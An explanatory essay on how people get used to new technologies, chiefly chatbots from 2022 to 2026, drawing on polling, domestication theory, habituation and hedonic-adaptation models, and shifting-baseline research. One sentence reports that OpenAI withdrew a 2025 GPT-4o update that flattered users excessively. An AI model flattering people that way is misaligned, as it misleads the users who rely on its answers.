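# How new technologies become ordinary, and whether that dulls the recognition of dangerous change

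## What it means for a technology to become ordinary

Normalization is the process by which people come to treat something they once found extraordinary as an unremarkable part of life. Railways, electric light, aeroplanes and the internet all went through it, and chatbots, programs that converse in everyday language, have been going through it since late 2022. Several fields study parts of this process. Psychologists study why people react less strongly to an event each time it is repeated, sociologists study how a new device becomes part of home and working life, and environmental researchers study how people judge a changing world against the conditions they last got used to.

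A technology can stop surprising people and still matter to them. Mobile phones became harder to do without over the same years in which they became less surprising. In *Taken for Grantedness*, Ling compares the mobile phone with the clock and the car, which also gained a critical mass of users and a set of beliefs in their favour, rearranged social life, and led people to expect one another to use them. Few people remark on owning a phone now, but someone who leaves it at home for a day may miss a change of plan, because everyone else assumed they would have it with them.

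### AI from November 2022 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. OpenAI then released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, an advanced voice mode on 30 July 2024 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to company notes cited in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). Two episodes in 2025 had more to do with users' feelings than with the product's abilities. In April OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people excessively, and in August many users protested when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

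The abilities of AI models changed more than the list of product names suggests. In 2022 ChatGPT often got school arithmetic wrong. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. By December 2026 the strongest models worked as agents, carrying out long jobs on a computer with little supervision, and had proved new theorems.

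### Five things that change at different speeds

"Getting used to" a technology can refer to changes in at least five things. Attention is how much people notice the technology and talk about it. Feeling is the delight or dread it causes them. Expectation is what they assume it will do, and therefore what would surprise or disappoint them. Classification is what they call it, and memory is what they still know of life before it.

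The first two are closely related, and one psychological model explains how they fade together. According to *Explaining Away* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2008), people attend to an event when it matters to them and they do not yet understand it. They react emotionally, look for an explanation and, once they have one, think about the event less and feel less strongly about it. Attention can therefore lapse because a person decides that the event is unimportant or because they decide, perhaps wrongly, that they understand it well enough. Wilson and Gilbert imagine two people who are equally surprised when a tornado destroys their homes. The one who can attribute the loss to God's will may suffer less. Similarly, a user who is satisfied that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" can stop wondering about it, whether or not that explanation is accurate.

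People's expectations of a technology can change while they keep paying attention to it. Someone who used to ask how a chatbot works and now complains that it has let her down is still thinking about it, but with different expectations. Dai and colleagues traced this shift among ChatGPT users on Reddit.

People can use AI products without thinking of them as AI. In a survey of 3,975 US adults in late 2024, Gallup (2025) found that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain AI. Many of the other 63% may never have known that the products contained AI, so the figures don't establish that these people had stopped thinking of them as AI.

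Memory is the hardest of the five to observe, because a researcher needs a record of earlier conditions to check it against. It also has the least effect on daily behaviour. A family can use the internet well without remembering how it once booked holidays or settled arguments, but it can't then compare life before the internet with life now.

Pew Research Center surveys of US adults give some idea of how unevenly awareness, use and feelings change. The table compares answers to three of Pew's yearly questions. The figures on awareness come from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), those on use from the same team's *Americans and AI 2026*, and those on feelings from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

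| Year | Heard or read "a lot" about AI | Ever used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 18% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 34% | 50% |
| 2026 | 48% | 44% | 52% |

(Pew changed the wording of the first two questions in 2026, so the last step in those columns is approximate.)

Awareness climbed for three years and then levelled off, while use more than doubled. The balance of feeling moved once, between 2022 and 2023, and has hardly moved since. If familiarity simply dulled feelings, the last column should have drifted back towards 38%, and it did not. But Pew asks which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is, so a dulled worry and an acute one produce the same answer. The total also stayed flat while age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the concerned share fell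 from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, which looks a lot like getting used to something, but rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30.

### Domestication

Sociologists of technology call the process by which a strange device becomes familiar "domestication", after the taming of wild animals. Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, traces the idea's best-known statement to a 1992 chapter by Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley on information and communication technologies in the home. They described four processes. A household manages the device's entry into the home (appropriation), gives it a physical and symbolic place there (objectification), fits it into the household's routines and timetable (incorporation), and shows it to outsiders, which also tells them something about its members (conversion).

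*Conceptualizing re-domestication* (Peil and Röser, 2023) traces how the internet became ordinary in the homes of 25 German couples, who were interviewed repeatedly between 2008 and 2016. In 2008 most of them kept the internet in a separate space, such as a study, a basement or a niche in the hallway. Wireless networks had been available since 2002 and some couples owned laptops, but they rarely carried them around the house because they associated computers with work and felt that work did not belong in the living room. This arrangement suited couples who went online a few times a week. It worked much less well when one partner, usually the man, was online far more than the other, or when both used their own screens in different rooms and began to complain about the lost time together. By 2011 a slight majority had found some way to bring the internet into shared rooms, and it eventually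 spread throughout the house.

Models of how innovations spread focus on the decision to acquire a technology, while domestication research studies what happens afterward. Two of its findings apply to normalization generally. First, making a technology ordinary takes work. People negotiate where a device goes and who may use it when, and sometimes they refuse to have it at all. Second, the process never ends. A divorce, a new baby or a rival gadget can disrupt a routine that seemed fixed, and the household then gives the device a new role (re-domestication) or no longer has a place for it (de-domestication). Norwegian researchers extended the idea beyond the home by studying how a whole society domesticated the car.

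The theory is less useful for understanding danger. Members of a household can bargain over consequences they can see, such as a partner who never leaves the study, but they have no comparable way to bargain over effects that fall on strangers or arrive in ten years. Peil and Röser also set aside small upgrades, such as replacing a smartphone with a more powerful one, because an upgrade by itself does not change how people live at home. That is reasonable for phones, but with chatbots the upgrade may be the important event, and it can arrive without a purchase. When OpenAI added GPT-5 to ChatGPT in August 2025, the interface stayed familiar and households had no new device to make room for.

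### Adoption, approval, trust and coping

Adoption means starting to use a technology, and it can come before or after normalization. Someone who has never flown pays no attention to a plane overhead, while a passenger on a first flight has adopted air travel but may still be nervous about it. Many people are familiar with chatbots but don't use them. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 87% of US adults had heard at least a little about chatbots and about half did not use them.

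Approval is harder to separate from ordinariness, partly because the word "normal" mixes the two. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 online participants about 20 everyday quantities. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal and a third gave the normal. Participants put average television viewing at four hours a day and "normal" viewing at about three. For 70% of the quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. So when a teacher says it is now normal for pupils to write essays with a chatbot, a listener cannot easily tell whether the teacher is only describing the practice or also accepting it.

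Chatbots are an example of a technology that people use and dislike. About half of US adults used them in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, were the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting a negative effect. Approval can also rise and then fall. In polling with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The increase in 2026 is not a good reason to think that AI had become strange again.

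Trust is a judgment about reliability. Plenty of drivers follow a navigation app every day and still check it against the road signs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found something similar with AI: between April 2025 and March 2026 the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, while the share who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time stayed at around 21%. The two do sometimes rise together. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that confidence in AI-generated information had improved somewhat since 2024, as daily use of chatbots went from 6% to 11%. Even so, 49% of adults had little or no confidence in it. (Pew's figure for daily use, 24%, is much higher, perhaps because AP-NORC was asking about chatbots as a source of information.)

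The most important contrast is with coping, which means reducing the harm that a change does. Suppose a family moves in beside a motorway and within a few months nobody mentions the noise. If the family has fitted double glazing, it is coping, because less noise reaches the bedrooms. If it has done nothing, everyone may still be sleeping badly and have only stopped talking about the noise. The two households look alike from outside. Unusual weather seems to resemble the second case. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) found in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* that such weather soon stops drawing comment but continues to lower people's mood.

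Silence about a technology is therefore weak evidence that people have dealt with it. It remains to be seen from the evidence on railways, weather and chatbots whether people also become less able to notice and respond to further change as their surprise fades. There is a respectable case that they do not. The novelist Ian McEwan, in a passage that Wilson and Gilbert quote, supposes that predictable things recede into the background so that attention is free for the unexpected. If he is right, a person who is bored by this year's chatbot is well placed to spot what is different about next year's, but only if the difference is large enough to stand out at once and the person compares the new chatbot with a fixed reference point. If a model improves in small steps, and users adjust their expectations after each one, it can keep improving without any single step standing out.

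## Habituation and hedonic adaptation: why the same wonder moves people less each time

Part of getting used to things involves no thought. In habituation, a response weakens as a stimulus repeats. To show how widespread the process is, *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* cites the sea slug *Aplysia*, which gradually stops pulling in its gill, and people, who stop turning towards a sound they have heard many times. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* dates to 2009, excludes weakening caused by tired muscles or senses, so a habituated animal can still respond but has learned not to.

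According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, psychologists largely agree on how habituation behaves but not on why. Habituation sets in faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and it carries over to similar stimuli. *Learning in Plants* adds that the response returns after a long break, or when a strong new stimulus interrupts the series. If astonishment follows the same pattern, someone who uses a chatbot every day will stop being astonished sooner than someone who tries one twice a year, and will also find another company's chatbot less striking on first use.

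Habituation can weaken defensive behaviour as well as reflexes. In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, mice were repeatedly shown something that normally makes them freeze. They then froze in 5 of 19 trials on the same day, 9 of 22 a day later and 8 of 21 after a week. Mice without that experience froze significantly more often. The habituated mice showed no significant recovery within the week, though the groups were small (seven or eight mice each).

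Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitization. Frederick and Loewenstein's review *Hedonic Adaptation* (1999) gives the example of a disliked roommate who becomes more irritating over time. According to one influential theory, habituation and sensitization work against each other during any series of repetitions, and sensitization, if it occurs, is usually stronger early on. Sensitization applies to pleasures too. People come to like pictures of strangers' faces just by seeing them repeatedly, and most adults enjoy something every day that they once found unpleasant, such as coffee or chilli. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne speculated that people tire of simple things and warm to complex ones. Chatbots are complex, so people could grow fonder of them even while finding them less surprising.

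### A neutral point that moves

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure or distress that a lasting change in circumstances first caused. The best-known way of modelling it goes back to the psychologist Harry Helson, who proposed in the 1940s that people judge each experience against an adaptation level, the level they currently experience as neutral. Helson took this to be the average of what they had experienced before. A later version, which Frederick and Loewenstein set out, gives recent experience more weight:

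AL(t) = aX(t−1) + (1 − a)AL(t−1)

u(t) = f(X(t) − AL(t))

Here X(t) is the level of whatever the person experiences in period t, AL(t) is the adaptation level, or neutral point, and u(t) is the felt response. The function f is zero when X equals AL and never falls as X rises further above AL. The number a sets the speed of adaptation, from 0, where the neutral point never moves, to 1, where the previous period alone determines it.

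Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the model with seven days of sales by, say, an encyclopaedia salesman. They set a at 0.5, let the felt response equal the difference between X and AL, and assume that he had previously sold three every day.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (X) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level (AL) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
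| Felt response (u) | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A salesman sells five encyclopaedias on Tuesday, which feels like a good day. On Wednesday he sells twelve, which raises his idea of normal, so selling five on Friday feels like a bad day. His sales stay at five from then on, and the disappointment wears off.

### What steady progress would feel like

The salesman's sales go up and down, whereas the abilities of AI models have mostly gone up. Suppose that a capability rises by a fixed amount g every year. Each year the adaptation level closes a fraction a of the gap between itself and the capability, and new progress adds g to the gap. The gap levels off at g/a, where the amount closed each year equals the amount added. With invented values of 2 for g and 0.5 for a, someone who starts fully adapted feels a gap of 2 in the first year, then 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. After that,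 each year feels about the same as the one before, even though the capability keeps rising.

Many technologies improve by multiplication, and there the result depends on how people perceive size. Helson assumed that perception is logarithmic, so that going from 1 to 2 feels like as big a step as going from 100 to 200. If the capability grows by a factor r each year, the gap in felt size then settles at ln(r)/a. With yearly doubling and a = 0.5, that comes to two doublings, so the adaptation level stays at a quarter of the present level. A user faced with a system 1,000 times as capable as the first one compares it with something about 250 times as capable, and is no more impressed than when the figures were 32 and 8. (Without the logarithm, the adaptation level would settle at a third of the present level and the gap would double every year, so people would become more astonished all the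 time. The flat feeling depends heavily on this assumption.)

People do notice a change of pace. In the table below, the capability has been doubling once a year for a long time, doubles faster for three years, and then returns to its old rate.

| Year | Doublings that year | Felt gap, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.9 |
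| 7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.2 |

Progress in years 6 to 8 is as fast as in years 1 and 2, but each year impresses people less than the one before. Someone living through year 7 could sincerely say that the technology had stalled. But the gap never falls to zero while progress continues. Taken literally, the model implies that steady progress produces a constant, moderate level of excitement, so it doesn't explain outright boredom.

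Real adaptation levels are also messier than a weighted average. People compare like with like. In one experiment that Frederick and Loewenstein cite, earlier weights affected people's judgments of heaviness much more when they looked like ordinary laboratory weights than when they were metal trays of the same mass. People are therefore likely to compare a new chatbot with last year's chatbot much more than with the librarian or tutor who used to do the same job. A single memorable experience can also outweigh years of ordinary ones. Russians who lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution apparently felt poor for the rest of their lives because they still compared their circumstances with their old wealth.

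Expectations can also move the neutral point in advance. Prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the hardest, presumably because they have begun to adapt to the freedom they expect. If users of technology also adapt in advance, months of advertising for a remarkable new model will make it less surprising when they first try it.

### Shifted levels and blunted senses

A person who feels less may have become better or worse at noticing differences. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a man in a seven-foot prison cell. When he arrives, he compares everything with freedom. The cell is dreadful, a nine-foot cell would be almost as dreadful, and he would do little to get one. After he adapts, the seven-foot cell feels neutral and the nine-foot cell looks like a real improvement, which he may work hard to get. He is happier than before and more alert to small differences, because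 feelings change most steeply near the neutral point and adaptation has moved that point close to both cells.

Desensitization would also make the prisoner less miserable, but by dulling his response to cells of any size. He would no longer suffer in the seven-foot cell or long for the nine-foot one. Frederick and Loewenstein compare this to the calluses that protect a fisherman's hands from his nets but may also leave him less able to tell good silk from bad. They also cite research in which repeatedly watching "slasher" films made people less aroused by the violence and less sympathetic to victims of violence in unrelated settings.

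The difference between a shifted adaptation level and desensitization matters for McEwan's hope that ordinary things fade in order to leave attention free. A shifted level supports his hope because it leaves people well placed to notice the next change, but desensitization does not. In principle, one could tell which has occurred by asking people who no longer marvel at chatbots to compare two chatbots. Those whose level has shifted should be able to tell which is better and care about it, whereas desensitized users would be indifferent to both.

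Some evidence suggests that repeated novelty need not dull people's reactions. Armenta, Jacobs Bao and colleagues (2014), in *Is Lasting Change Possible?*, describe a study of managers whose job satisfaction jumped when they changed jobs and fell back to its earlier level within a year. Managers who moved several times got a fresh boost each time. However, a new job brings new people and problems, while a new version of a familiar chatbot may bring much less that is new.

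Even when adaptation works well, differences far from what a person is used to seem small. To a graduate student living on a $10,000 fellowship, a starting salary of $65,000 hardly seems better than one of $60,000. A few years later, when she earns $60,000, she may move to another city for the extra $5,000. Similarly, people used to today's AI may see little difference between two much more powerful future systems, even if one is far more dangerous. They would begin to care about the difference only as AI approached that level of power.

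### Adapting by explaining

Wilson and Gilbert leave the moving reference point out of their model. They object that adaptation-level theories give little guidance about which earlier experience people will compare a new one with, and that people often lack the attention to compare at all. In their sequence of attending, reacting, explaining and adapting, adaptation depends on whether a person has made sense of the event, which requires working out what it is, why it happened and what it means for her own goals.

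The model therefore predicts that feelings, including pleasant ones, will last longer when the event that caused them is hard to explain. Wilson, Gilbert and two colleagues tested this by showing people an uplifting film about a real football player and then two equally happy accounts of his later life. Some participants learned which account was true. Five minutes later, their good mood had faded more than that of participants who were still unsure. The unsure participants also reported thinking about the accounts more.

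In another of their experiments, students in a library received a dollar coin attached to a card from "The Smile Society". Every card had the same vague text, and half also had the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?" above it. The questions added no information, yet the students who got them were less cheerful five minutes later. The researchers think the question-and-answer format made the gift feel explained, which would mean that an explanation can end someone's curiosity even when it is empty.

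People also have to keep explaining some objects to themselves because the experience of using them changes. A television keeps showing new programmes, while using a hammer today is much like using it last year. Wilson and Gilbert expect people to adapt more slowly to objects like the television. On this view, a household robot with a fixed set of routines should become ordinary quickly, and one that keeps doing unfamiliar things should hold attention for longer. A chatbot is like the television, unless someone uses it only for a repeated task, such as writing the same kind of email every morning.

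Wilson and Gilbert's model has weaknesses, several of which they acknowledge. They cannot directly observe the act of explaining, and "explanation" covers so many mental processes that it is hard to say what would not count as one. Their experiments lasted only minutes and used mild events. The adaptation-level model explains more clearly why people underrate gradual improvement, but Wilson and Gilbert better explain why someone might lose interest in a technology that is still changing quickly.

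### Houses and lottery wins

Evidence about larger changes comes mostly from research on happiness. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, many of whom lived on dirt floors under cardboard, tin or plastic. The charity TECHO offered some of them a small prefabricated house with a raised floor and a sound roof. It could not build enough for everyone, so it chose among the eligible households in each settlement by lottery. The sample covered 2,373 households in 74 settlements. Surveyors returned about 16 months after families received their houses in some settlements, and about 24 months after in others.

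At 16 months, families offered a house were much more satisfied with their quality of life than families who had lost the lottery. By 24 months, this advantage had shrunk by 60%. On an index that combined satisfaction with life and with the floor, walls, roof and protection from rain, 47% of the gain had disappeared. On both measures, the winners were still more satisfied than the losers. Frederick and Loewenstein had suggested that people should not adapt much to things they need for survival, but this seems at least partly wrong for shelter.

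The lottery makes it very likely that the houses caused the initial gain. The evidence for the decline is weaker, because the settlements that got houses first were not chosen at random, and the researchers compared different settlements at a single time rather than following the same families. The early and late settlements did look similar before building began. When the countries were analysed separately, the decline was statistically significant only in Mexico, though its relative size was similar in all three. Wear could explain some of the decline, but a house probably wears little in eight months. It is more likely that the families had grown used to roofs that still kept the rain out.

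Lottery winners are the most famous case of hedonic adaptation, but the original evidence is thin. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman surveyed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million within the past year. The winners rated their satisfaction at 4.0 on a five-point scale, against 3.8 for a comparison group. Many readers concluded that winning the lottery does not make people happier. But a study of only 22 winners can easily miss a modest lasting benefit, and Galiani and colleagues point out that the sample was also selected.

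Later studies with more data found lasting benefits. Stockholm University researchers surveyed almost 5,000 Swedish lottery players and found that winners were still more satisfied with their lives many years later, according to the university's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?* Winners also tended to be happier, but that effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A later paper on Swedish players, *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits*, notes that winners were still more satisfied with their finances more than a decade after a win, and that they spent the money slowly. Oswald and Winkelmann used German data in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* and found that wins raise people's satisfaction with their income.

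The Swedish results tentatively suggest that people can still value a change after it stops lifting their mood. Something similar may be true of useful technologies. Someone who feels nothing when she switches on a washing machine would probably still say that it makes her life better.

### What people do not get used to

People who live with noise often become less tolerant of it. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a study in which Neil Weinstein interviewed residents four months and sixteen months after a highway opened nearby. Their irritation did not fall, and the share who thought they would never adjust rose from 30% to 52%. Among other residents, whom he interviewed only once, fewer than a third of those interviewed at four months brought up the noise unprompted, compared with more than half of those interviewed at sixteen. Wilson and Gilbert attribute this to the irregularity of traffic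 noise, since people do adapt to predictable sounds such as a ticking clock.

Uncertainty about a threat has a similar effect. In a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, those who learned they probably carried the gene were upset at first but had recovered their earlier well-being after a year. By then, the people with inconclusive results were worse off than those who had received bad news. This may be relevant to fears about AI, which rarely concern a harm with a known date and size.

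Some losses have lasting effects on happiness even when they are certain. Armenta and colleagues report that people who become disabled or unemployed recover only part of their earlier happiness on average, and that the effect of losing a job can persist after the person finds another. But people adapt to marriage within about two years, and in general they adapt faster and more completely to good changes than to bad ones. If the same is true of technology, delight at AI should wear off sooner than worry about it.

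### From happiness to surprise

None of these studies measured surprise at a technology, so they apply to it only by analogy. The analogy probably understates how completely surprise fades. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that some things, such as an average pizza, are pleasant without being better than usual, and suggest adding a constant, C, to the model to represent this: u = C + f(X − AL). The constant can be large for pleasure in a useful tool, but it must be close to zero for surprise, because people aren't surprised by events they fully expect.

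Ratings are also hard to interpret, because people may change how they use a scale while their feelings stay the same. Someone who called a chatbot "amazing" in 2022 and calls a better one "fine" today may have raised their standard for "amazing". *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that research on happiness has overestimated adaptation for this reason. In its data on changes over ten years, only 147 of the 1,127 people whose satisfaction had changed enough to be considered met even a loose definition of adaptation.

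Physical measurements avoid the problem of labels, but their results are mixed. In one experiment that Frederick and Loewenstein review, earlier exposure to threat lowered people's ratings of a threatening situation and also the electrical response of their skin, which suggests that they really were less alarmed. In a study of prisons, however, inmates in denser quarters did not describe their surroundings as more crowded, even though their sweatier palms showed a physical reaction.

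A final problem is that AI keeps changing. When a stimulus and the response to it rise together, nobody can tell whether people have adapted. Frederick and Loewenstein would count a constant response to a growing stimulus as adaptation. Pew found that about half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in every year from 2023 to 2026, while the models became far more capable. By Frederick and Loewenstein's standard, that could be a sign of adaptation, but only if the stimulus grew for the people surveyed. Someone who asked a chatbot for recipes in 2023 and still did in 2026 may have seen very little of the improvement.

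## Shifting baselines: judging change against a recent past

A person who has adapted emotionally may still know that things used to be different. The encyclopaedia salesman who feels nothing about selling five sets a day can look up what he sold last month. Environmental researchers study shifting baseline syndrome, in which people lose track of the earlier conditions. They judge change against a recent past, or against the part of the past they lived through, and so miss the full extent of the change. Soga and Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), attribute it to a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of what the environment used to be like.

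### Fisheries scientists and Houston schoolchildren

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in 1995, in a one-page essay called *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation started work, stocks were smaller, and the smaller stocks became normal. If a stock halves during each of three successive careers, each generation reports a loss of 50%, but by the end 87.5% of the fish have gone.

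The scientists could have learned about the earlier stocks from old accounts of catches. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly complains that many of them dismiss such accounts as anecdotal. So the earlier stocks were forgotten partly because of professional standards for what counts as evidence.

People had observed the pattern before 1995. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes a precursor from 1903, when Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, asked fishers whether the supply of Murray cod was holding up or falling off. Their opinions changed remarkably evenly from the youngest to the oldest, which he took as a sign of how matters were "drifting". The paper also describes a more extreme case, in which the oyster reefs that once lined much of southern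 Australia almost disappeared and later scientists were unaware of the loss until historical research uncovered it.

Also in 1995, the psychologist Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman published *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*. They interviewed 72 children in the first, third and fifth grades in Houston, a city with oil refineries and badly polluted waterways. About two-thirds of the children said they knew about air and water pollution, and they could often explain it well, but only a third thought Houston had any. In *Environmental Amnesia* (2015), Kahn explains that people need to compare a place with a cleaner one to recognize that it is polluted, and these children had seen few cleaner places. He went on to develop the idea of environmental generational amnesia, which he defines in *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026) as each generation's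 habit of taking the environment of its childhood as normal.

The Houston interviews suggest amnesia but don't demonstrate it. Kahn and Friedman did not compare the children with older residents, and some of the children may have learned at school that pollution is something that happens elsewhere. The children lacked a comparison with other places as much as with the past. A child who had spent a summer somewhere with clean air might have noticed Houston's pollution without knowing anything about the city's history.

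### Telling amnesia from other mistakes

Papworth, Rist and colleagues tried to make the idea testable in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). They distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what earlier conditions were, from personal amnesia, in which people who lived through those conditions forget them and come to believe that things were always as they are now.

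They set two conditions that a researcher must meet before claiming either generational or personal amnesia. Data other than people's memories must show that the environment changed, and any changes people report must be consistent with those data. If older or more experienced people then describe the past differently from younger ones, the reason may be generational amnesia. If people think present conditions also held in the past, the reason may be personal amnesia. Without the data, a researcher can confuse amnesia with two other errors, change blindness and memory illusion.

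| Explanation | What happened | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | Conditions changed | Experienced people know about the change, newcomers do not |
| Personal amnesia | Conditions changed, and these people lived through it | The past was like the present, because they have forgotten |
| Change blindness | Conditions changed | Nothing changed, because they never noticed |
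| Memory illusion | Conditions stayed the same, or changed in some other way | A change took place that did not, or not as they recall it |

Personal amnesia and change blindness are hard to tell apart in practice, because in both cases people say that nothing has changed. Separating them requires evidence of what people noticed at the time, such as a diary. Definitions of the syndrome also vary. In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) count all four errors as forms of it.

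Papworth and colleagues applied their test to birds in Yorkshire, England, where they could check memories against population records. They asked 50 people to name the three most common species at the time and the three most common in the past. Although bird populations had changed, 36% named the same three species for both periods, which is what personal amnesia would produce. Older people were more accurate about the past, which fits generational amnesia.

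This evidence is thin, because the 36% amounts to 18 people, and someone with no memory of the earlier birds might repeat the first list just to have an answer. In a stronger test, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) questioned 330 people online about ten British bird species and compared the answers with long-term monitoring data. Older people's accounts of the past matched the data significantly better than younger people's. Older people were also more likely to think that three declining species needed conservation. What people know of the past may therefore affect what they want done, though older people could also care more about birds for other reasons.

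People's ability to recognize the birds by sight was more closely associated with how well they understood the trends than their age was, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). This suggests that people can learn about a past they never saw. A later study of specialists supports this. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (2021), researchers interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitored or managed birds in England. Those with long experience and those with little gave similar estimates of how common six species were at the time and had been at their peak. The researchers calculated that a larger sample might have revealed a difference, but one too small to matter in practice.

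*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the fullest survey of the evidence. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages or amounts of experience perceived the environment. Of these measures, 64 showed a clear direction, and in 55 of those (86%) older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer environment or perceived more change.

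That is a large majority, but a tiny difference between age groups counts the same as a huge one. The studies averaged 2 out of 5 for quality. In research on depleted resources, mostly fisheries, 22 of 23 measures pointed the same way, and Soga and Gaston suspect that some studies without a clear result were never published. They also did not require each study to check people's perceptions against records, so some of the older people may have been nostalgic rather than well informed.

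### Weather that people stop mentioning

The bird studies are about what people remember. In their study of American weather, Moore and colleagues measured what people choose to mention and, separately, how they feel. Their study is therefore more useful for telling whether a change has become less harmful to people or only less surprising.

The researchers collected all the tweets sent from identifiable places in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million users. They classed a tweet as being about weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked this method by hand on 6,000 tweets. The number of weather tweets in a county each week was their measure of remarkability, or how much comment an event draws. They then compared each week's temperature with the average for the same county and time of year in 1981–1990. Because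 the climate had changed more in some counties and seasons than in others, they could test whether people's response to the same unusual temperature depended on how often they had experienced it in the previous 15 years. They controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but less so as that weather recurred. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the old average prompted extra tweets when such cold was new, but not in counties that had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. The response to unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, although those estimates are less precise.

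From the rate at which comment faded, Moore and colleagues worked out which years people were using as their baseline. The result is a weighted average:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

B(y) is the temperature that people treat as normal in year y, T(y−k) is the temperature k years earlier at the same time of year, and the weights w add up to 1. People base their sense of normal weather on the weather of two to eight years ago, with most of the weight on the years from two to four ago. This baseline includes nothing more than eight years old, whereas the adaptation level in Helson's model always keeps some influence from the distant past.

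As with the adaptation level, steady change produces a constant gap between the baseline and the present. Imagine a place that warms by 0.05°C a year. If all seven years had equal weight, the baseline would on average be five years out of date, so the weather would seem about 0.25°C warmer than normal in the tenth year and also in the eightieth, when the place would have warmed by 4°C. When Moore and colleagues applied their actual weights to high-emissions climate projections, temperatures stayed only slightly above what people would expect throughout the 21st century. In about a quarter of years, Americans would find the weather cooler than normal.

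People might have stopped commenting on unusual weather because they had adapted to it. If they had bought warmer coats or insulated their houses, a cold week would do them less harm and be less worth mentioning. To test this, the researchers used two standard programs to score the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. Unusual cold and humid heat both made people's posts more negative, and they still did after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the weather. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered as they commented less. It did not, so Moore and colleagues conclude that people had come to expect the weather but were still harmed by it. They call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies, though a real frog will jump out if it can.

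The finding deserves some caution. The tweets cover less than three years, so the researchers were comparing places with different histories, not following people as they got used to the weather. They found no sign of recovery, but that doesn't show there was none, especially for heat, where the data are sparse. Worse mood on Twitter is also only one kind of harm, and air conditioning could save lives without improving it. When the researchers included drier places, unusual heat had a smaller effect on how much people commented, possibly because the sample then took in hot states like Arizona, where many homes have air conditioning. If so, people there were coping with the heat, but they had begun to do so decades before the study.

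Still, the study suggests how fading surprise could affect whether people recognize a danger. In a preliminary analysis, more residents believed in climate change in counties where recent temperatures were high relative to the shifting baseline, even after allowing for total warming since the 1980s. If that relationship is causal, people partly judge whether the climate is changing by whether the weather still surprises them, which is a poor guide when their idea of normal weather keeps shifting with the climate.

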